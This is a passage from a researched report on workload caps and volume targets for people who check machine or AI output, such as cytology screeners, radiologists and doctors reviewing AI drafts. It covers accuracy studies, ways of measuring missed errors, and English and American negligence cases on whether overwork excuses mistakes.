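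Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a task force on these limits for the American Society of Cytopathology, objects that the figure of 200 was extrapolated (Elsheikh 2012). The fastest screener in the manufacturer's trial screened for 4.2 hours a day, and the researchers scaled the result up to eight hours to get an average of 230 slides a day.

At 200 slides a day, a screener has 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide takes 48 seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the screener would have 8.9 seconds per field. Halving the volume gives the screener almost four times as long to look at each field because the other tasks take the same time per slide at any pace.

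### Accuracy below the cap

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three screeners to speed up over eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, then about 15% faster than that. Colleagues rescreened every slide. Elsheikh also describes a second study that used the same design with another company's imaging system.

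The table converts both workloads into the official count, which is the number of slides multiplied by 0.5 plus the share read in full.

| | First system, usual pace | First system, fastest pace | Second system, usual pace | Second system, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Share read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Official count | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
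| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |

Detection fell in both studies while the screeners were still well within the legal limit of 100. In the first study, the rise in missed slides alone could be due to chance, but the fall in abnormal findings is too large to be. The borderline slides that screeners still reported were also more likely to test positive for the virus that causes cervical cancer. This suggests they had raised their threshold and were passing milder abnormalities as normal.

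The two studies involved only six screeners over a few weeks, with no comparison group working at a steady pace. Elsheikh also worked on both studies. The task force nevertheless recommended that laboratories keep the average at or below an official count of 70 and limit screening to seven hours a day.

The first study also shows that a target can affect people without being compulsory. Elsheikh and colleagues told the screeners that the higher number was an expectation, not a quota, but they treated it as a quota. Two of them used a timer. They stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues, and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They also ran out of slides before the end of their shifts, so they could have worked more slowly and still finished.

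No single number separates safe from unsafe workloads. In a laboratory where screeners read only 8 to 35 slides a day by hand, those with lighter loads were still more accurate than those with heavier ones. A lower cap also means paying more screeners. A laboratory with an official count of 1,000 slides a day needs at least 10 screeners if the cap is 100 slides each, and at least 15 if it is 70. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough.

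New York has a stricter cap of 80 gynecologic slides, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate screener. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the cap to 100 for everyone and dropping the individual exception, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

### When AI makes the cap irrelevant

A newer AI system from Hologic scans the whole slide and shows the screener a gallery of suspicious cells. Under Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each review counts as half a slide, so the limit is again 200 reviews a day.

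Hologic's trial partly supports a faster pace. Reviewers using AI found 81.5% of high-grade or worse abnormalities, compared with 74.0% by microscope, though they also raised more false alarms. At one of the four laboratories, however, detection fell from 87.4% to 77.5% with AI, according to the FDA's figures, so a laboratory can't predict its own accuracy from the average gain.

The 12 screeners' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and speed had almost no relation to the share of abnormal slides they found. This doesn't show that hurrying is harmless, because the trial compared naturally fast people with naturally slow ones, none of whom had to meet a target, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues made the same people work faster. More than a third of the trial's slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening.

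*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US laboratory that adopted the system in August 2024. Daily cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7. The laboratory handled about as many cases as before with an average of 8.1 screeners a day instead of 10.4. One screener, who did only this work, went from 61 cases a day to 122.

If all 122 were AI reviews, they would count as only 61 slides, so the cap would not have prevented even this doubling. The share of cases reported as negative fell from 93.8% to 91.8%, which is reassuring because hurried screeners in the earlier studies reported more negatives. But the researchers, one of whom works for Hologic, did not check the results against biopsies, so the extra positives could be real abnormalities or false alarms.

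A cap on machine-sorted work therefore depends as much on how regulators count an item as on the number they set. Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal time allowances per slide, updated from their work over the previous two to four weeks. That would suit naturally fast screeners, but it could also reward hurrying, since a screener who skims slides would get a shorter allowance and could then receive more slides.

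### Quota bans and limits on reading

A law can also ban the target instead of capping the volume. Since 2022, California has barred pharmacy chains from setting quotas for tasks that require a pharmacist's or technician's licence. Under the ban, a pharmacist can stop to query a prescription without missing a quota. But the ban does not reduce the number of prescriptions or add a second pharmacist, so the pace may stay the same.

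It is hard to tell whether the ban has reduced dispensing errors. California did not pass a law requiring pharmacies to report medication errors until 2023, so there is no comparable statewide count from before the ban.

The United States has no such cap for radiologists, and opponents argue that any number would be arbitrary. Readers can recognise an obvious cancer on a chest X-ray in a quarter of a second, but may miss a subtle one however long they look. Forcing people to slow down could also make them second-guess correct findings. If each radiologist reads fewer scans, the remaining scans must wait unless someone works longer.

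These opponents point to the 80-hour week for doctors in training. Bertrand Bell, who led the New York commission behind it, later admitted to working out the number informally on his porch. Shorter hours improved trainees' lives, but studies have not found a consistent benefit to patients' safety.

Opponents of volume caps would let radiologists regulate themselves. That works less well for radiologists paid per scan, who lose income by slowing down. Differences between radiologists are a good argument against one limit for everyone, but not against personal limits based on measured accuracy, which cytology laboratories already have to set for their staff. Personal limits for radiologists could start from the 19 to 26 brain and spine scans per shift that Ivanovic and colleagues proposed.

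### Planted errors

To set a personal limit, an employer has to know what each reviewer misses. Airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapon. Similarly, at least two cytology laboratories in Wales added known positive slides to those that staff were rechecking, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020).

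Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI drafts, ten of which contain a real error, and the employer plants errors in another 40. The reviewer catches 28 of the planted errors, a catch rate of 70% (plausible range 55% to 82%). The employer knows where the planted errors are, so it can calculate this rate without rechecking the other drafts.

Planting errors also raises the share of faulty drafts from 1% to almost 5%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The measured catch rate therefore applies to reviewers who are receiving planted errors, and it might fall if the employer stopped planting them.

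The method adds 4% to the workload in this example. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are mostly wrong drug names and the AI mostly leaves out symptoms, the employer will overestimate how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. Staff must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, because a false dose left in a patient's record is dangerous.

Evans and colleagues showed that planting cases can work in a real clinic by adding mammograms to a US hospital's ordinary workload. With AI drafts, researchers have mostly planted errors in simulations, as Biro and colleagues did. An employer could plant errors to test a volume target, but it would need about 350 at each pace to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%.

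A laboratory can also measure misses without planting anything. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how screeners at McGill University's hospitals looked at 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds each before a colleague screened them in full. Any abnormality that the quick look catches and the full screening doesn't is a real miss. This method still overestimates accuracy, because both people can miss the same abnormality.

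### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives. A simple remedy is to make them record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. If the two differ, they notice the disagreement and have to explain it to themselves.

Fogliato and colleagues tested reading order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Agreeing less often helps only if the radiologists' own answers are better than the AI's in the cases where the two differ. With very accurate software, answering first could make the final result worse.

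In the breast screening study of second readers, final accuracy was also higher when a person gave the first opinion than when AI did. But the two conditions differed in both who read first and what the second reader saw, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reading order alone.

Judging first also limits how much time AI can save. A radiologist who has to read the scan properly before opening the draft saves time on dictation but not on reading. For visit notes, a quicker version might be enough. Before opening the draft, a doctor could write down the four or five main points of the visit, then check that the draft includes them. At 20 seconds per patient, this would take about five minutes in a day of 16 patients. It might catch the most important omissions, but only if the doctor remembers those points.

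### Links, flags and a second model

Software can also make each check faster. If a draft links every statement to the line of the transcript behind it, the doctor doesn't have to search for that line. Cutting each check from ten seconds to four would reduce the time for a 30-statement note from five minutes to two, although the links don't help with omissions.

Uncertainty flags mark the statements that the model rates as least reliable. They save time if most of the model's errors are in those statements, but they could make the other errors harder to catch, because reviewers may assume that unflagged statements are correct.

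In cytology, screeners can miss abnormal cells even when a machine directs them to the right place. In the studies that Elsheikh reviewed, most missed slides had abnormal cells in at least one of the fields the machine had selected for the screener. Hologic's newer system has a similar limit. In a test of 30 abnormal slides, its gallery always included at least one cell that reviewers recognised as abnormal, but reviewers in the main trial passed 8.3% of abnormal slides as negative. The test was small, but it suggests that many of those misses happened because reviewers misjudged the cells they were shown, not because the system failed to select abnormal ones.

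The results for AI drafts are similar. The highlights that Bedi and colleagues tested drew attention to more omissions, but there was no evidence that the finished summaries improved. A second model can check every draft without fatigue. But even the better list-based checker that Fox and colleagues tested failed to flag most notes with an omission, so a reviewer can't assume an unflagged note is complete.

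### A glance at everything, or a full check of a few?

Suppose a reviewer has 50 minutes for 100 AI drafts, ten of which contain an error. The reviewer can spend 30 seconds on every draft or five minutes each on ten of them. Assume that a five-minute check catches 90% of errors.

| How the reviewer picks the ten drafts | Errors among them | Errors caught | Catch rate a 30-second look needs to match this |
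|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| With a fair risk score | 4 | 3.6 | 36% |
| With a very good risk score | 8 | 7.2 | 72% |

A quick look at every draft catches more errors than a full check of selected drafts if its catch rate is higher than the share of errors in the selected drafts multiplied by the full check's catch rate. If a full check of a random tenth catches 90% of the errors in those drafts, the quick look has to catch only more than 9% of all errors, which should be easy when they are visible on the page. It might catch fewer omissions from a long consultation, because nobody can compare a note with a 20-minute visit in 30 seconds. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, would almost certainly have caught more mistakes by reading a small fraction of the claims properly.

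Cytology laboratories have compared rechecking a sample in full with rechecking everything quickly. US laboratories must fully recheck at least 10% of negative slides, whereas British ones adopted a 60-second look at all of them. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis* (Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of the quick look and compared the results with those for full rechecks. The quick look found about 47% of the extra abnormal slides that a full recheck of every slide would have found, and 79% of the high-grade ones. It would therefore find 4.7 times as many extra abnormal slides as a full recheck of a random 10%, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones.

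The comparison doesn't hold review time constant. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) timed the supposed 60-second look in Brazil. It took between 1.5 and more than four minutes once they included changing slides and recording results. They put a normal full reading at six to seven minutes. If a quick look takes 2.5 minutes and a full reading 6.5, the time needed to look quickly at every slide would be enough to fully recheck 38% of them. The quick look would still find more, but only slightly more when abnormalities of all grades are counted. If it took more than about three minutes, it would find fewer.

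In the Brazilian results, the quick look also had less of an advantage for serious abnormalities. Among 3,067 slides first reported as negative, the quick look found five high-grade abnormalities, and the full recheck of roughly a tenth of the slides found four. These numbers are too small to overturn the pooled result, but they suggest that a quick look can miss serious cases.

Utagawa and colleagues also ask why only 10% of women should receive the extra care. A random check is indeed a poor way to protect individual patients, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the AI's error rate. A check of high-risk drafts can't do this because those drafts are not typical. A reviewer could spend most of their time on the drafts with the highest risk scores and fully check two random drafts a day. Over 220 working days, those 440 random checks would be enough to estimate an error rate of 4% to within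 about two percentage points, provided they catch nearly every error.

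## Is an excessive workload a defence to a negligence claim?

Neither English nor American law treats an excessive workload as a defence in itself. Judges consider pressure when deciding what a reasonable professional would have done, most readily in a sudden emergency. A professional who skips a basic check to meet an employer's target has a much weaker excuse. Patients can also claim against the employer, but their lawyers rarely base the claim on workload, partly because it is hard to prove that a lower target would have prevented the injury.

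### Inexperience does not lower the standard

The leading English case on junior doctors, *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), involved a failed check. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. The junior asked a senior registrar to check an X-ray showing the catheter, but the registrar missed the mistake too. The Court of Appeal found the registrar negligent but excused the junior, who had asked for the check.

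Two of the three judges held that hospital doctors must show the skill appropriate to the post they fill, however little experience they have. The third, Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, thought it wrong to call doctors negligent for lacking skills they had taken the post to learn. He preferred to ask whether the hospital was at fault for relying on them. The House of Lords later set the award aside over causation, as the New Law Journal explains, but did not reconsider the standard of care.

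In *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to a doctor on a night shift. Parents had called an ambulance before 5am because their 13-month-old daughter's eyes were rolling. The doctor spent about 25 minutes on the consultation but never found out why they had come at that hour. She diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent the girl home. The girl had meningitis, which left her with brain damage and profound deafness.

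The trial judge thought only a more experienced doctor could be expected to draw out the missing fact. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that doctors at every level should know how to ask why a patient has come. One of the judges, Rupert Jackson, acknowledged that junior doctors work long hours under considerable pressure, but this did not change the result.

The trial judge also noted that parents often bring feverish children to hospital at night without any particular trigger. The Court of Appeal replied that even if most of these children are not seriously ill, that is no excuse for failing to identify the one who is. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who signed a draft without opening the scan could not justify it by saying that the drafts are nearly always right. The low-prevalence effect may explain why people miss rare errors, but it is unlikely to excuse skipping a basic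 step.

Missing something subtle is easier to defend. The trial judge found that the doctor was not negligent in failing to notice that the girl was unusually quiet, because it might take a senior doctor to notice that. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether the judge was right.

### What pressure can excuse

An argument based on lack of time differs from one based on lack of experience because it concerns the circumstances rather than the person. In *Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), the High Court dismissed a claim over a missed brain tumour. *Navigating the Uncharted Territory* (Kazarian, 2024) quotes the judge's remark that emergency doctors "do not have the luxury of long and mature consideration". The judge said that the standard of care has to reflect that reality.

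Two years later, the barrister James Badenoch gave doctors a bleaker message. Rimmer (2017), in *Workload pressure no defence against clinical negligence, barrister warns*, reports that doctors often asked him whether judges would take into account "the impossible conditions in which some doctors work", and that he said they would not.

The two positions are compatible if Badenoch meant that a shortage of resources does not excuse care that falls below the standard. In *Mulholland*, the judge considered the pressure at an earlier stage, when deciding what the standard required in a busy emergency department. A doctor with four urgent patients can reasonably see the sickest one first, but can't reasonably record an examination that never took place.

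The UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is later and carries more authority than either. Michael Darnley went to an emergency department with a head injury. A receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would normally have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court decided in Darnley's favour, although it recognised that emergency departments work under "colossal pressure" and said this could be highly influential in deciding whether staff were negligent.

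The Court of Appeal's earlier judgment in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* records that national guidance called for triage within 15 minutes, but that experts on both sides agreed a busy department might not always manage it. The trial judge found that it was not negligent to leave Darnley waiting 19 minutes without seeing a nurse. Pressure on the department therefore helped to explain the delay, but it did not excuse the wrong information he was given, because correct information would have taken no longer to give.

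This suggests that professionals who check AI output can defend a backlog more easily than a hurried signature. A radiologist who leaves ten scans unread at the end of a shift can cite the workload, but one who signs them unread has also wrongly told other doctors that someone has looked at them. Because a backlog can harm patients too, the radiologist would still need to put the urgent scans first and tell the hospital about the rest.

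### An emergency, a shortage or a choice

When professionals blame their workload, courts have good reasons to distinguish between a sudden emergency, a long-standing staff shortage, and a pace the employer set to make more money.

An overworked professional has the strongest defence when a sudden emergency caused the overload. In *Wilsher*, the judge Michael Mustill said that courts should be slow to find negligence when an emergency forces a doctor to do too many things at once. *What standard of care should hospitals be held to* (2020), a note on the Covid-19 outbreak by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, says that this remark, about "battle conditions", was not part of the decision and so does not bind later courts. Claims about pandemic care could have tested the remark, but Kazarian found no reported British negligence claims of that kind at the time of writing.

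Even in an epidemic, staff have to carry out basic checks. Kazarian describes *Pope v NHS Commissioning Board* (2015), in which a patient with flu symptoms visited a walk-in centre during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The nurse did not measure the patient's blood oxygen because the equipment was unavailable, but she also failed to check pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. The court found a breach of duty. The lack of equipment could not explain all the missed checks, since a nurse can count breaths without it.

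A chronic shortage is a weaker excuse because the hospital has had time to respond. 39 Essex Chambers gives the usual answer, that an organisation without the resources to provide a service safely should not provide it. That makes sense for a new screening programme, which can invite fewer people, but it is harder to apply to an emergency department, because patients may be worse off if it closes.

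Scholars disagree about how far the law should allow for a lack of resources. In *Systemic Negligence and NHS Hospitals* (2021), Heywood reports Christian Witting's argument that courts should modify the standard of care when underfunding causes a system to fail, because hospitals can't control their budgets. Rachael Mulheron objects that patients at a well-funded hospital would then have a better chance of winning than patients at a poorly funded one. Heywood would keep the same legal standard everywhere and treat resources as one of the circumstances. Donal Nolan's *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence* (2013) defends lowering the standard in some types of case.

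A court is unlikely to accept a high target as a defence from an employer that set it to increase its profit. The employer created the shortage itself, and accepting the defence would let it lower the standard of care it owes patients by demanding more work. The employee's position is more sympathetic, but a court would still ask what a competent professional would have done, which may be to check fewer items, but properly.

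Employers often have mixed motives for raising targets, though. A public hospital might do so to shorten a waiting list, and English judges accept that a hospital's duty to one patient coexists with its duties to others. If AI saves enough time to cover the higher target, the employer doesn't need to justify the workload and the professional can't use it as an excuse.

### Claims against the hospital

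In England, a hospital trust is usually vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it has to pay for their mistakes even if its own management did nothing wrong. Individual NHS doctors are therefore very unlikely to pay compensation themselves, as Heywood notes. They still have to face the accusation and possibly an investigation by their regulator.

A patient can instead argue that the hospital organised care negligently. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a hospital ran its maternity and gynaecology services on two sites, and the specialist needed for difficult births could be at either. The second twin was born 68 minutes after the first and had severe disabilities. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable because it could not satisfactorily explain the delay. Lord Justice Mustill said that insufficient resources were "not necessarily" an answer to a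 claim that the system was unsafe.

Heywood describes other successful claims of this kind. In *Robertson v Nottingham Health Authority* (1997), the hospital had no effective system for passing information between nurses, midwives and doctors on different shifts. In *Lorraine v Wirral* (2008), the hospital retrieved a pregnant patient's old records only if she mentioned a possible complication herself. Staff can follow such a system correctly and still put patients at risk.

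Despite these successes, such claims are uncommon. Heywood suggests that lawyers find it easier to identify a person who made a mistake than to prove what a reasonable system would have been. In *Campbell v Borders Health Board* (2012), a Scottish judge rejected a claim that a hospital should have had a system for delivering a baby within 30 minutes of an emergency decision. The family had not specified what the system should have included, such as more midwives or porters. Heywood thinks this asks too much of patients, who don't know how the hospital runs. Lawyers also have little financial reason to make the harder argument, because the hospital has to pay for an employee's mistake anyway.

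*FB* shows what a claim can miss as a result. The ambulance crew had written down that the girl's eyes were rolling, but the doctor did not receive their notes with the other papers. The Court of Appeal said it was hard to see how this could be excused. But the girl's lawyers had not included this failure in their claim, so the case depended entirely on the doctor's questioning.

A complaint about a volume target would be more specific than the complaint in *Campbell*, because the patient could cite the target and propose a lower one. But causation would be harder to prove, since English law usually requires patients to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the negligence.

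Suppose reviewers catch 60% of AI errors at 50 drafts a day and 50% at 65, as in the earlier example. Out of 100 errors, they miss 40 at the lower target and 50 at the higher one. If they would still catch everything at the lower target that they catch at the higher one, only 10 of the 50 misses are due to the increase:

Chance that the higher target caused a given miss = (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%

That is well below the 50% the patient must exceed. On statistics alone, the patient could win only if the higher target more than doubled the share of errors missed. Someone who sues over the reviewer's own carelessness avoids this problem, because they only need to show that a competent check would have caught the error. Heywood considers causation about equally difficult to prove in both kinds of claim, but for moderate increases in workload it looks harder in claims about the system.

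Evidence about the particular case could supply the missing proof, for example computer logs showing that the reviewer never had time to open the file. English courts have also sometimes accepted that negligence made more than a negligible contribution to an injury when medical science can't establish whether the injury would have happened anyway. Kazarian expects the courts to keep this exception narrow.

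### American courts

American law starts from professional custom, so a doctor can defend a fast pace by showing that competent colleagues work at the same speed. If a whole industry speeds up, an unsafe pace could become the accepted one. The American Law Institute's 2024 standard, which is based on competence instead of custom, makes such a pace easier to challenge.

English judges have a similar safeguard. A doctor can rely on a responsible body of medical opinion only if that opinion is logical. Kazarian lists criteria that Mulheron drew from the cases, including whether the experts considered limits on resources, conflicts between patients' needs, and any clear and simple precaution that would probably have prevented the harm. Opening the scan before signing the report is a clear and simple precaution.

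Some American courts explicitly allow for limited resources. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), a patient died after abdominal surgery, and Mississippi's supreme court rejected the old rule that judged doctors only by local practice. It instead required them to be as competent as doctors across the country who work in the same field and have similar facilities, services, equipment and options. A doctor in a small hospital is therefore not negligent for failing to use a scanner the hospital doesn't own.

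It is unclear whether a lack of time counts as a lack of resources in a negligence claim. The argument that it does is stronger for the only doctor in a rural hospital than for one of 50 radiologists in a profitable company. Both would still have to use the options they have, such as asking for help or marking a report as preliminary.

Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so hospitals are not automatically liable for their mistakes. Claims that the hospital itself was negligent are therefore more useful than in England. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals must oversee the care on their premises and enforce adequate rules to ensure its quality. The patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem. Staff complaints about a target could be evidence of this.

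The closest precedent for a volume target is *Jones v. Chicago HMO* (2000). A mother called her family doctor's office about her sick three-month-old baby, and the doctor recommended castor oil. The baby had meningitis and was left permanently disabled. Her insurer had assigned the doctor more than 4,500 patients, although evidence in the case suggested a limit of 3,500. Illinois's supreme court allowed the mother to take the insurer itself to trial for assigning the doctor too many patients.

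Juries can also award punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the patient. In *Advocat v. Sauer* (2003), a nursing home resident's family presented evidence that the owners had understaffed the home to save money. The jury awarded $63 million in punitive damages, which the Arkansas Supreme Court reduced to $21 million. A heavy workload is not normally enough for such an award. The plaintiff usually has to show that managers knew about a serious danger and disregarded it, so internal emails about speed and profit can matter more than how fast staff had to work.

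### Lawyers have to refuse excess cases

The legal profession has a stricter rule for its own overworked members. In Formal Opinion 06-441 (2006), the American Bar Association said that public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, must give every client competent and diligent representation. It made no exception for heavy caseloads.

A public defender with too many cases must first ask a supervisor for relief, such as a transfer of cases or a stop on new ones. If the supervisor does nothing, the lawyer must go to more senior managers. As a last resort, the lawyer must ask the court for permission to withdraw from enough cases to represent the remaining clients properly. If the judge refuses, the lawyer must continue and do the best work possible. Supervisors who know about an excessive caseload and fail to act can also break the ethical rules.

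Some courts have supported lawyers who refused new cases because of their workload. In 2012, Missouri's supreme court held that a judge should not have assigned a new case to a public defender's office that had already reached its limit. In 2013, Florida's supreme court allowed the Miami-Dade public defender to seek relief from new lower-level felony cases, after hearing that lawyers there were each handling around 400 cases a year.

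Overwork may not protect lawyers who carry on without seeking relief. In 2017, Missouri's supreme court put a public defender on probation for neglecting clients, although he had been overloaded and ill. These rulings concern appointments and professional discipline, so they don't decide whether a client could win damages. But they show that a profession can expect its members to refuse work they can't do properly, even when their employer assigns it.

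### Can an employee really say no?

Refusing work is more realistic for public defenders than for most people who check AI output, because a judge can order their employer to stop assigning cases. A hospital radiologist can't ask a judge for this, and if they refuse the last 15 scans, a colleague has to read them or the patients have to wait. An employee paid per item also loses income by refusing, and one who misses a target may lose the job, as UnitedHealth's former case manager says she did.

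Texas partly protects nurses who believe that an assignment would be unsafe. They can invoke a "safe harbor" procedure, which triggers a review by other nurses. The employer may not retaliate, and the state board may not discipline the nurse for accepting the assignment while the review is pending. The procedure does not protect the nurse from a patient's negligence claim. It was also designed for particular assignments, so it would suit a single unmanageable shift better than a permanent quota.

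English employment law may also allow overworked employees to sue their employer, at least when the workload endangers them. In *Johnstone v Bloomsbury Health Authority* (1991), a junior doctor's contract required him to work 40 hours a week and be on call for up to 48 more, on average. He said the hours were making him ill. The Court of Appeal decided by two to one to let his claim proceed. Browne-Wilkinson, who had dissented in *Wilsher*, reasoned that the hospital could choose how much overtime to demand but had to consider the doctor's health when choosing.

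The case later settled, so no court decided whether the hours were unlawful. The case would also be of limited use to a reviewer whose target harms patients but not the reviewer's own health. For example, a radiologist can dictate too quickly for seven hours a day without becoming ill.

A partial refusal is more practical. Reviewers can check the riskiest items first, leave unsigned any they can't check properly, and tell the employer in writing how many they can manage. The written warning would help show that they acted reasonably, and it would make it harder for the employer to say it didn't know. But it would not protect a reviewer who then signed the remaining items unread, because it would show that they understood the danger.

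### How the rules might apply to checking AI

No English or American court appears to have ruled on a negligence claim against a professional who checked AI output under a volume target. The closest English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which concerned lawyers' duties to the court. A junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and the High Court considered whether to begin contempt proceedings against her.

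The court decided not to, partly because of her inexperience and difficult working environment, but it referred her to her regulator. Her circumstances did not make the false citations acceptable. The court also said there were questions about the people who had supervised her and allocated her work, and it told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers use AI properly.

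NHS England's guidance on AI scribes calls for a "meaningful review" of every note, and patients could use it to help show what a safe system requires. According to Kazarian, following guidelines is strong evidence of reasonable care but does not guarantee a defence, and courts may expect those who depart from them to explain why. A hospital that adopted this guidance and then gave its doctors 30 seconds per note would have to explain how they could follow it. Doctors who signed the notes without reading them would still be accountable for doing so.

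## Do records of how fast someone worked prove negligence?

Computer records of a professional's pace can support a negligence claim, but they rarely prove one. The patient has to show that a competent professional would have found what this one missed. Juries in Maryland and Georgia both found for the patient after hearing that radiologists had read scans quickly, but they also heard that the abnormalities were visible on the scans. In experiments, mock jurors blame a radiologist less for the same mistake if the radiologist looked at the scan twice, which takes time that a volume target may not allow.

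### What an audit log can show

Radiologists view scans in software that can record when they open, scroll through and close each one. Reporting software also records when they sign the report. Electronic patient records keep similar logs for notes and messages. A patient's lawyer can demand these logs in a lawsuit.

A log of how long a scan was open shows the most time someone could have spent looking at it. A radiologist who had a scan open for 40 seconds may have spent half that time on the telephone. The log doesn't show where they looked, and it may leave out work in another program, such as checking an older scan.

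Logs are most convincing when they show little or no review. If a radiologist signed an AI draft without ever opening the images, the log proves that they did not verify it. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim comes close to that. A reading that took several minutes is much harder to interpret.

Michael Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer, describes a Florida case in the ACR Bulletin (2020). A 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported a bruise on the scalp but allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull, and the man later died. The radiologist was already trying to settle when the family's lawyer obtained the computer log. It showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images of the head and neck, or 0.56 seconds per image. The family's lawyer called the reading lax and used the figure to negotiate a larger settlement.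 The parties agreed on $2 million.

### What the juries decided

In the Georgia case, 74-year-old David Bochenek fell down the stairs in 2018, and a radiologist working remotely from Thailand read the scans overnight. The preliminary report described the spine as normal for his age, so the emergency doctor removed his neck brace. Within hours he lost the use of his arms and legs. In March 2025 a jury awarded his estate $15.5 million, according to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice verdict*.

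An audit showed that the radiologist had read two of the CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer compared this with a study from New Zealand, where the average radiologist took more than 15 minutes for both. The gap is large, but many competent radiologists are faster than average. A preliminary overnight report is also usually shorter than a final one, so if the study timed final reports, the comparison exaggerated the difference.

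Carey explains in *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* that speed was only one of four points the lawyers put to the jury. Another was that the hospital's radiologist had found a widened disc and possible fractures on the same spine scan. The defence replied that this second radiologist already knew what had happened to the patient.

The jury may also have had to decide whether there was gross negligence, which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. It means, roughly, a failure to take even slight care. Under Georgia law, patients who sue over emergency care must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence" (Stein, 2013). Carey reports that the family's lawyers set out to meet this standard, but neither news account quotes the questions the jury had to answer. Evidence of pace matters more under this standard because a very short reading suggests how little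 care the radiologist took, while a missed fracture shows only that they made a mistake.

In the Maryland case, Mary Raver had a CT scan for a lump in front of her ear, and the radiologist called it a normal variant. It was cancer, and by the time of the trial it was terminal. WMDT's *How a Cancer misdiagnosis sparked the largest Malpractice settlement in Wicomico County* reports that the jury found that the imaging practice had breached the standard of care and that a correct diagnosis would more likely than not have saved her life. The jury awarded her more than $3 million.

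Neither finding required the jury to decide how many scans a radiologist may read in a day. Jurors heard that the radiologist read an estimated 110 to 130 studies on a normal day and could have spent only about five minutes on her scan, according to *Medical Malpractice Verdict* (2024). But 110 to 130 studies at five minutes each take 9 to 11 hours, so the five-minute figure may be a long working day divided by the number of studies. If so, it doesn't show how long he spent on her scan.

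The medical evidence was more direct. Two other radiologists, who didn't know which side's lawyers had contacted them, found the abnormality exactly where Raver had felt the lump. A jury could have found the practice negligent on that evidence alone, though the number of scans may have made the mistake look less forgivable.

In an older lawsuit, a 54-year-old woman claimed that her radiologist had missed a breast cancer because he read 162 radiographs that day, compared with a published average of 50 to 70. She sought punitive damages for "sacrificing quality patient care for volume", according to ARRS's *Guidelines Offered to Help Radiologists Avoid Malpractice Suits* (2000). The radiologist had discovered the mistake himself a year later and noted it in his report.

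A radiologist who reads 162 radiographs in eight hours has almost three minutes for each, a pace no faster than that of radiologists in most studies of chest X-rays. The published average covered a wider range of procedures and came with warnings that case mix, interruptions and the length of the day all affect it.

No jury seems to have decided that claim. Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the radiologist settled for $1 million. He feared that his insurance wouldn't cover punitive damages and that a trial would harm his reputation. In this case and the Florida one, allegations about pace helped the patients negotiate, but no court ruled on whether the pace was negligent.

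### Is half a second per image too fast?

Defenders of fast reading argue that it is normal. Their calculation starts from an ordinary American private-practice workload of 14,000 billing units (RVUs) a year. A radiologist who reads only CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis needs about 34 a day to reach that total. An average CT examination had 679 images in 2010, so a seven-hour day allows:

(7 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ (34 × 679 images) ≈ 1.1 seconds per image

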